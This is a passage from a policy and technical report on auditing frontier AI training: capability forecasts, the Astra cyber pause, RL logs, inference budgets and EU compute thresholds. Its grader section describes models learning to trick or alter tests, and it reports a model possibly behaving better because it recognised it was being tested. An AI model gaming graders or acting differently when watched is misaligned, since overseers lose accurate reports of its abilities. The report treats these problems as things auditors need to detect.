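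The Code also requires forecasts. Signatories divide most risks into measurable tiers defined by capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. For each of these risks, they must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must state its assumptions and uncertainties. They send the full framework to the AI Office but may publish only a summary.

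These forecasts have an advantage over most of those in earlier sections because they concern dangerous abilities instead of loss or general benchmarks. They also give dates, and although a wide range of dates would be hard to prove wrong, the AI Office could score a developer's estimates over several years. Developers have a reason to care about their record, because the Code requires their safety margins to account for how accurate similar assessments have been.

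Before release, the developer must give the AI Office all test results that matter for understanding the risks, describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare scores across model versions. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five is a very small sample, because if the developer had marked 10% of the answers wrongly, there would be a 59% chance that none of the errors appeared in it. The developer must normally update this report at least every six months for the most capable of its models on the market. It must also keep a detailed description of its tests for at least ten years after release.

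### Current practice at the leading developers

Anthropic has moved away from basing its public commitments on tests at fixed multiples of compute. According to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. That promise required well-timed tests. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead promises a public Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. These duties apply only to models that are deployed, at least within the company, so they do not cover a checkpoint that staff have only tested.

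Anthropic tests its models during training. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described tests on several snapshots from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions that had not learned to refuse requests. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on iterative model evaluations. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment and acknowledges that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, which is a reason to space tests closely.

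OpenAI's governance framework, which is also the public summary of its framework under the EU Code, commits the company to less than the Code's language might suggest. Under the governance framework, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including development. Before deployment, the company compares test results with performance levels set in advance. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Such a rule would give the company a strong reason to have recent test results each time it decides whether to continue a run.

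Google DeepMind's 2024 framework called for early-warning evaluations that would flag a model if it might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. This is a good design because a developer that tests less often has to set the warning threshold lower. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level.

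Tests can record only the abilities and behaviour they were built to measure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had not caught the problem, so it paused access and built new ones. Running the old tests throughout training would have missed the problem too.

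Outsiders may soon see more of these records. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, including METR, would start assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure on-site environment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he leads, has also begun working with embedded evaluators. He had earlier proposed giving them access similar to that of employees. Assessors with this access could see results from unfinished models as they come in, which would make it much harder for a developer to drop an awkward test from the series.

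### OpenAI's warning about Astra

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports the scores of finished models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and planned as if each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the forecast on December 10, which gives outsiders an independent date for it.

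The forecast relied on only two models, which differed in more than the amount of training. At the pace of improvement between them, the score would have reached 100% within about six weeks, after which the test could not have measured further progress. But the forecast was right in direction, since OpenAI later rated several models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

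OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. The early finding was one reason, and another was that other OpenAI models had recently exploited the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

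Further tests confirmed the warning. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model met the Critical threshold, the first time the company had given any model that rating. OpenAI had therefore acted on preliminary evidence 25 days before this confirmation, and before release. If it had waited until it was confident, work on Astra could have continued under weaker security for most of that time.

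The August statement is much weaker as an audit record. It contains no scores and does not identify the checkpoint or the stage of training. It also omits the date OpenAI had last run the same tests, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra gained the ability that week or months earlier. An auditor with the full series of results could narrow down the timing, and could retest stored checkpoints if the gap between tests was wide.

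The top tier for cyberattacks in OpenAI's governance framework has almost the same definition as Critical, and no OpenAI model had reached that level before Astra. Under the Code, the full version of the framework should include OpenAI's estimate of when a model would reach that tier, so the AI Office may also be able to compare that estimate with August 2026.

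## Why pretraining loss misses gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute

Capability tests matter even more after pretraining. Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before RL begins, so it doesn't reflect gains from RL or from using more compute to answer. These have been some of the largest recent gains in capability, and an auditor needs records other than the pretraining loss curve to check claims about them.

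### What RL optimises

In RL, the model learns from text it has written itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a common version of the method. The model writes 16 answers to a maths problem, and a program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software then calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average for that problem:

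$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

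This procedure does not reward the model for predicting web pages or a company's code. A model can learn to check its work, or to try another approach when the first one fails, while its loss on ordinary text stays the same or rises.

RL software logs a quantity called loss, which an auditor could mistake for pretraining loss. In this version of RL, the advantages for each problem add up to zero, so the logged loss stays close to zero whether or not the model is improving.

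RL can also be a small part of total compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, so the share has probably grown since.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

The clearest evidence that loss misses these gains comes from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The December 2026 article that presented the company's loss curve includes his comparison of several models' losses with their scores on a capability index. 机器之心 reports these figures, and the last column adds scores from Epoch AI's public Epoch Capabilities Index.

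| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version ("3.6") | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic losses come from different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

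Both indices use item response theory, a method from exam design. It estimates the ability of each model, $\theta_m$, together with the difficulty $d_b$ and steepness $a_b$ of each benchmark, so that this formula comes as close as possible to the actual scores:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(\theta_m-d_b)}}$$

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a first version of the index, based on nearly 40 benchmarks. The index rates model ability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale, and a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. This makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks overlap enough. The size of a point depends on the formula, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

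Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. For the seven models in the table, the two indices differ by no more than two points. This is some evidence that Anthropic's private benchmarks don't create the pattern, though the two versions share a method and some data.

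GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on Anthropic's index, or 18 on the public one. Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, so 18 points is about three years of progress, but OpenAI released o3 11 months after GPT-4o. The difference is also much larger than the uncertainty, since the 90% intervals are 124 to 131 for GPT-4o and 145 to 149 for o3. The step from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the October version is less certain, because the October model's interval is 130 to 139.

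GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores about 10 points lower on either index. The difference in loss equals more than a year of OpenAI's progress at its pre-2026 rate. A limit on how low a model's loss could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RL. o3 also uses more inference compute because it writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, and developers may have changed other parts of later training. Lorica plausibly credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3, but the index scores alone don't show how much RL contributed. Kaplan also chose these examples to argue against relying on loss alone. Over longer periods, loss and capability have tended to improve together.

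Pachocki, whose proposal Kaplan was answering, doesn't dispute the gap. According to Larsen and colleagues, his own list of challenges includes advances outside pretraining.

The opposite mismatch can also occur, as in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but capability indices stayed on trend. An auditor therefore can't convert a fall in loss into index points at a fixed rate.

RL may explain when each company sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic sped up simply because it began large-scale RL for reasoning a year or so after OpenAI. Others attribute the change to coding agents that help with AI research. There are too few public scores to decide between these explanations,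 but an auditor who could see when each company increased its RL compute would have a much better chance of doing so.

### What an RL log contains

An RL log typically records the average reward, the pass rate on held-out problems, response length and the compute used so far. The reward is the least reliable guide to ability because it is measured on the training problems. Khatri and colleagues' runs used the same problems several times, so the model could partly memorise them. Developers may also drop problems that the model always solves or add harder ones, which lowers the average reward even though the model has not got worse.

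The held-out pass rate avoids most of this. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 maths problems. Every 100 training steps, they had the model attempt each one 16 times and logged the share of correct answers. This is the closest RL equivalent of held-out loss, but it covers only one kind of problem rather than a broad range of text.

Response length shows how much of an improvement might come from longer answers. In Khatri and colleagues' main setup, the model could write up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before the software made it stop and answer. If the pass rate and response length both double during a run, some of the gain may disappear when users allow the model fewer reasoning tokens. But length is an imperfect measure of thinking. According to 机器之心, Kaplan cites an OpenAI finding that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

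GPU-hours measure compute as poorly in RL as in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues found that one way of organising the work left the chips idle less often and reached the same performance in fewer hours. To compare runs, an auditor would need the number of operations, counted separately for generating answers and updating the weights.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that developers facing a limit on pretraining loss might add ordinary next-token prediction to the RL stage. The last entry in the pretraining log would then exclude some of the improvement in next-token prediction, as well as the gains from RL.

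### Forecasting the pass rate

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether RL is predictable. They fitted the held-out pass rate *R* with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here *C* is RL compute, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

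Their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61. Suppose a run with this ceiling starts at 0.35 and has an exponent *B* of 1. The possible gain is 0.26, and the run achieves half of it at the midpoint, for a pass rate of 0.35 + 0.13 = 0.48. At nine times the midpoint compute, the run has achieved 1/(1 + 1/9), or 0.9, of the possible gain, and the pass rate is 0.35 + 0.234 = 0.584. Another ninefold increase in compute would add only about 0.02.

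The ceiling is hard to estimate early on, much like the irreducible loss in pretraining. The table compares this curve with one that has a ceiling of 0.75, an exponent of 0.83 and a midpoint at 2.4 times as much compute. These constants make the two curves agree at the first curve's midpoint and at a third of the midpoint's compute.

| Compute, as a multiple of the first curve's midpoint | Ceiling of 0.61 | Ceiling of 0.75 |
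|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.376 | 0.379 |
| 1/3 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.534 |
| 9 | 0.584 | 0.649 |

With 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, chance variation in the answers alone gives a standard error of up to 0.004. An auditor with the records up to the midpoint could not tell the curves apart. At twice the midpoint compute, the curves still differ by only 0.011, so a forecast that is accurate there is weak evidence about the ceiling.

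In their main test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and compared it with the rest. The later pass rates followed the curve closely. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and checked it up to 45,000, and it again matched closely.

This is good evidence that a stable RL run can be predictable, which many people had doubted. But the extrapolations covered only a two- to threefold increase in compute, compared with 300-fold or more for the loss forecasts in earlier sections. The forecasts also came from the early part of the same run instead of from smaller runs, so a developer could not have made them before the run started.

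Khatri and colleagues excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from most fits because including early results made the fits unstable. This is reasonable, but how much to exclude is another choice a developer should make in advance.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe, so the same model can have different ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and the choice of training objective also made a large difference. Some recipes that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings. A developer could therefore fit its curve correctly, conclude that a model will never solve more than 52% of a set of problems, and be wrong because a different number format would raise the ceiling. Curves like this can support a forecast for a particular run, but they are poor evidence that a model can't acquire a dangerous ability.

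### What RL does outside its training problems

Khatri and colleagues took their held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such forecasts also work for other subjects. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the benchmark scores from the first 200 steps, then continued both runs to step 350, bringing total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps.

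They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

$B_{\text{lin}}$ sets the rate of improvement, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. During the extra training, the maths run stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the run with added coding problems levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. These outcomes were hard to predict from the early records.

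Forecasts up to about twice the compute were reliable for maths benchmarks and for the average score. They were less reliable for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more. Similarly, in pretraining, averages are easier to forecast than individual tasks.

It was hard to predict whether performance outside maths would improve or get worse. Cheng and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same maths problems. Both models got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems improved the Qwen model's coding, but not all of its other abilities. A rising pass rate in an RL log is therefore little evidence about abilities the developer did not train, including dangerous ones. The developer has to test those separately, before and after RL.

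### When the grader is wrong

All of these curves show improvement only if a higher reward means a better answer. In a coding task, the grader may run a few tests and give full marks if they pass. A model could get those marks by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results, or by changing the tests. RL makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, so a model that finds such a trick by chance can learn to use it regularly.

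A model that learns to trick its grader can also do so on problems held out of training if the same grader marks them. Suppose the held-out pass rate rises from 35% to 61%, and 8 points of the final figure come from such tricks. The model's real pass rate is 53%, but the log shows a smooth curve to 61%. Even if that curve matches the developer's forecast exactly, the forecast overstated the real pass rate by 8 points.

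This can happen in many places in a large RL run. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, each a set of tasks with its own grader, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If a model learned to cheat in one of 1,000 equally large environments and its pass rate there rose from 40% to 100%, the overall average would rise by only 0.06 percentage points. To notice the change, an auditor needs the pass rate for each environment.

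The auditor also needs the raw answers. Reading a random sample of those that passed is slow but effective. If 5% of them passed by cheating, a sample of 60 would include at least one such answer about 95% of the time. The auditor can also regrade the stored answers with a stricter grader. If the gap between the two scores widens during the run, that would suggest the model is learning to exploit flaws in the first grader. The log should also record each correction to a grader, because fixing a flaw can suddenly lower the pass rate without any loss of ability.

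Kaplan thinks that heavy RL on a weak base model is riskier than the same RL on a strong one. According to 机器之心, he compares four Claude models that entered later training at the same time. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. These scores support his view, but he calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for recognising tests, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

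### What more attempts can do

A finished model can also do better without any further training if its user pays for more inference compute. The simplest way is to let it try many times. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{N}$$

The chance of at least one success is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which answer is right. This is often easy in hacking, since an attack either gets into the system or doesn't, and hard for something like a business plan.

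A benchmark score of 5% doesn't lead to the same result. If the model solves one problem in 20 every time and never solves the others, its score after 50 attempts will still be 5%. The general formula, known as Pass@N, has to average over the problems after accounting for the repeated attempts:

$$\text{Pass@}N = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1-(1-R(x))^{N}\right]$$

$R(x)$ is the model's success rate on problem *x*, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all problems. An auditor can't calculate Pass@N from the average success rate alone, because it requires the success rate on each problem. With many attempts, the result depends mostly on problems that the model rarely solves.

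RL can increase the share of problems a model solves in one attempt while reducing the share it solves in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 1% of the time. On average, it solves 1% of the problems with one attempt at each and almost 100% with 1,000. After RL, it solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four. It now solves an average of 54% with one attempt at each, but only 60% with 1,000.

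Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after RL, with one attempt and with 1,024, and often found this pattern, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised the Qwen model's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The Gemma model's score on the same task rose with 1,024 attempts but fell with one.

Their explanation is that RL changes how often a model chooses each strategy. On 240 questions, RL reduced the average number of different strategies in the Qwen model's answers from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of its answers after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but others may have been too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

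A safety auditor therefore can't conclude from a low score after RL that the model lacked the ability beforehand. If the developer releases the base model's weights, or someone steals them, other people can make many attempts with the base model or train it differently.

### Why a capability claim needs a budget

Inference compute can partly replace training compute. The philosopher Toby Ord, drawing on earlier studies, estimated in 2025 that matching the gain from 100 times the pretraining compute takes roughly 1,000 times the inference compute. He also estimated, from OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models, that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

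These are rough averages, and the rates will differ between tasks. The exchange can be worthwhile even at a poor rate, because a developer has to pay for pretraining before it has a model, while a user can save inference compute for the few problems that matter most. Someone who wants to break into one valuable system could spend 1,000 times the usual amount of inference compute on it. Training logs would not show this, because it happens after training.

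A claim about what a model can do should therefore come with a curve of the model's score against the inference budget. In this invented example, each attempt at a problem has a 50% chance of success for a quarter of the problems on a test, 5% for another quarter, 0.1% for a third quarter, and zero for the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 66% |

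If a developer has promised stronger security at a score of 50%, it would correctly find the model well below the threshold with 10 attempts and above it with 100. If an attempt costs a dollar, a serious attacker could easily afford 100, so a test with 10 attempts does little to rule out an attack. The score is still rising at 1,000 attempts, so 66% is a lower bound on what the model could do with a larger budget.

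The curve should show tokens and cost as well as attempts, because one long attempt may work better than many short ones. Cost also matters because a claim based on a dollar budget can become false when prices change, even if the model stays the same. If the price of inference falls by 90%, the same budget buys ten times as many attempts.

A single token budget can also distort comparisons between models, since some make better use of extra tokens than others. Anthropic's index has a similar problem because, according to 机器之心, the company tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the setup available to the public. This may put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, but it doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 if both were tested in the public setup.

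### The records that would fill the gap

For each stage of RL, a developer should keep the starting checkpoint, the version of every environment and grader, and the result on each held-out problem. The log should include response lengths, the number of operations used to write answers and to update the weights, and a random sample of raw answers from several points in the run. The developer should also keep a dated copy of any forecast of the final pass rate, as with a loss forecast.

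The gains from RL and from inference are easier to separate if the developer also keeps the base model. An auditor can then test both the base model and the RL-trained model with a small and a large inference budget. The difference between the two models at the small budget shows how much RL helped without extra inference. Comparing it with the difference at the large budget shows whether the two gains are additive, or whether RL mainly taught the model to make better use of long answers. For a fair comparison, the auditor would first have to adapt the base model, as with any other pretraining checkpoint.

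Kaplan proposes that developers keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model. According to oaoage, these would cover overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that developers would find it harder to fake a low capability score than a high loss, because they would have to make their product worse or lie about it. That is probably true for models on sale, but it is less convincing for a model that a company uses only internally, because nobody outside would notice if the company tested it with too small a budget.

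## How training compute is counted and when it must be reported

Laws on advanced AI rarely mention loss curves or pass rates. Under most of them, a model's coverage depends on its training compute, and the EU also requires developers to report the figure. Compute is useful to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before a model exists, and an inspector can compare the estimate with chips and electricity bills. But developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. In December 2026, an Anthropic co-founder disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had each used less compute than the threshold in US state laws.

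### Counting from the model's design

Earlier sections used the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND*, which counts six operations for each of the *N* parameters on each of the *D* training tokens. Two are for processing the token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four are for working out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the token.

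A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An auditor can get the number of tokens from the training log by multiplying the steps by the batch size, and the number of parameters from any checkpoint.

*N* should include only the parameters that are active for each token. Marin's largest model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. Counting all 535 billion would raise the count from 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model above the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵.

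The rule also leaves out the computation used to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this adds about 8% to the rule's estimate when the model trains on sequences of 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it more than doubles the estimate. Developers usually train on such long sequences only briefly, but an auditor should check how much of the training used them.

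### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts with the machines:

$$C = n \times R \times U \times t$$

Here *n* is the number of chips, *R* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, *U* is utilisation (the share of peak speed the run achieved) and *t* is the time in seconds. If 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 40% utilisation for 60 days, the total is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

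Every input except the number of chips leaves room for error. Utilisation varies with the software. For example, OPEN-1B's dropped from about 27% to 5% on the same machines. Peak speed depends on the number format, since an Nvidia H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The time should exclude interruptions. Meta's OPT-175B job ran for less than 60% of the time, so a count based on calendar days would have been almost double the true figure.

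The hardware method includes compute used on branches that engineers later abandon, while multiplying 6*N* by the number of tokens used to train the finished model leaves it out. A developer that rewinds training as often as the K2 Team did should state which branches its compute figure includes.

An auditor with both sets of records can turn the hardware formula round and calculate the utilisation that a declared figure implies:

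$$U = \frac{C}{n \times R \times t}$$

If the developer with 16,000 chips declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its 60 days, the implied utilisation would be 11%. The developer may have a good explanation, such as other jobs running on the same machines, but would have to provide it.

### What belongs in the total

The EU's AI Act counts the cumulative compute a developer uses before deployment to make a model more capable, through activities such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (recital 111). Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model was trained partly on text generated by a model with 300 billion active parameters, and then went through RL.

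| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing synthetic data | 2 × 300 billion × 3 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| RL | 8 × 70 billion × 1.6 trillion tokens | 0.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |

Writing a token takes only two operations per parameter because the weights don't change. In RL, the model writes each token and then trains on it, which takes eight operations per parameter, two for writing and six for training. Answers that the developer discards without training on them still take two operations per parameter per token. A developer that declared only pretraining would leave out 30% of this total.

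Merging models takes almost no compute, but a cumulative count should include the training compute of every model that went into the merge. If a developer averages the weights of two separately trained models that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the count should come to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When the merged models share a base, as with the K2 Team's five RL domains, the developer should count the base once and then add the compute for each branch.

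Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is harder to classify. Generating those outputs counts as synthetic data generation, but the recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model, which could be a hundred times what the small model's training used. Including that compute would put nearly every model distilled from a frontier system above the threshold, but without it, a distilled model's total is much lower than the compute it would have needed if it hadn't learned from the larger one.

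### The EU's thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the AI Act. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about that much compute. The threshold is indicative, and a model that can only play chess falls outside the rules even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

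The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law then treats it as a model with systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about twice the threshold amount of compute. Marin's largest model used a quarter of the threshold amount.

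A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Since developers reserve chips long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run starts. The Commission could therefore learn of a model months before anyone can test it. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it.

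A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute, even after release. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model from the start of pretraining as part of one lifecycle, so a model could cross the threshold through RL a year after its release.

Other companies can add more compute to the model before they take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission, those duties apply to them only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company could add up to 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is generous, considering that DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained its reasoning abilities from RL that took less than 4% of its pretraining compute.

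A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. As support, the European Commission asks for benchmark results, either actual or forecast, "for example based on scaling analyses". Forecasts of the kind covered earlier can therefore have legal consequences. The developer bears the burden of proof and must meet its obligations while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument but later learns that the information was misleading, it can change its decision.

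A developer in this position benefits from a low forecast, but even an honest forecast could mislead the Commission. Bhagia and colleagues' careful forecasts for two open models were about 10 points too low on some benchmarks. The Commission should ask how accurate the developer's earlier forecasts were and compare the new one with the finished model's scores.

### When an estimate straddles the line

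Developers may use any counting method as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For the estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the worked example, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. If an estimate is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

The hardware method may not give a clear answer either. Suppose the developer's machines logged 300,000 chip-days across all three stages, again with a peak speed of 10¹⁵. The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation and 9.1 × 10²⁴ at 35%. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training on it, so average utilisation is especially uncertain for a run with much RL and synthetic data. The developer could narrow the range considerably by measuring utilisation separately for each stage.

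A developer that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP should probably notify the Commission. Read literally, the guidelines only require it to keep monitoring at that level. But it must also notify if it can foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold, and slightly more than doubling the RL stage would push the model over. If the developer doesn't notify and the model turns out to exceed the threshold, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the developer.

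### What EU developers document

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation unless they qualify for the open-source exemption, which doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The EU Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form for this documentation. Its compute entries cover the number of operations and how they were estimated, the training time in calendar days and hardware days, and the energy used.

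These entries allow cross-checks. The 16,000-chip run would appear as 960,000 chip-days, from which the AI Office could calculate the implied utilisation. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.5 kilowatts, the run would have used about 35,000 megawatt-hours. To understate its compute, a developer would also have to understate the chip-days and energy, for which its data centre and electricity supplier have their own records.

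The form has no entry for a loss curve, and the AI Office normally sees the documentation only if it asks. The Office can also request more, including training logs, when it needs them to assess compliance. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules. It can also fine them for supplying incorrect or misleading information. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

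The Commission can change the thresholds to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This power matters more as training becomes more efficient.

### The federal reporting duty that lapsed

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reports had to cover training plans, security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. They did not have to include training logs.

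The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to turn this into quarterly reporting, including on runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. The rule would have given officials a dated statement of what a developer intended to train, which an auditor could have compared with later claims.

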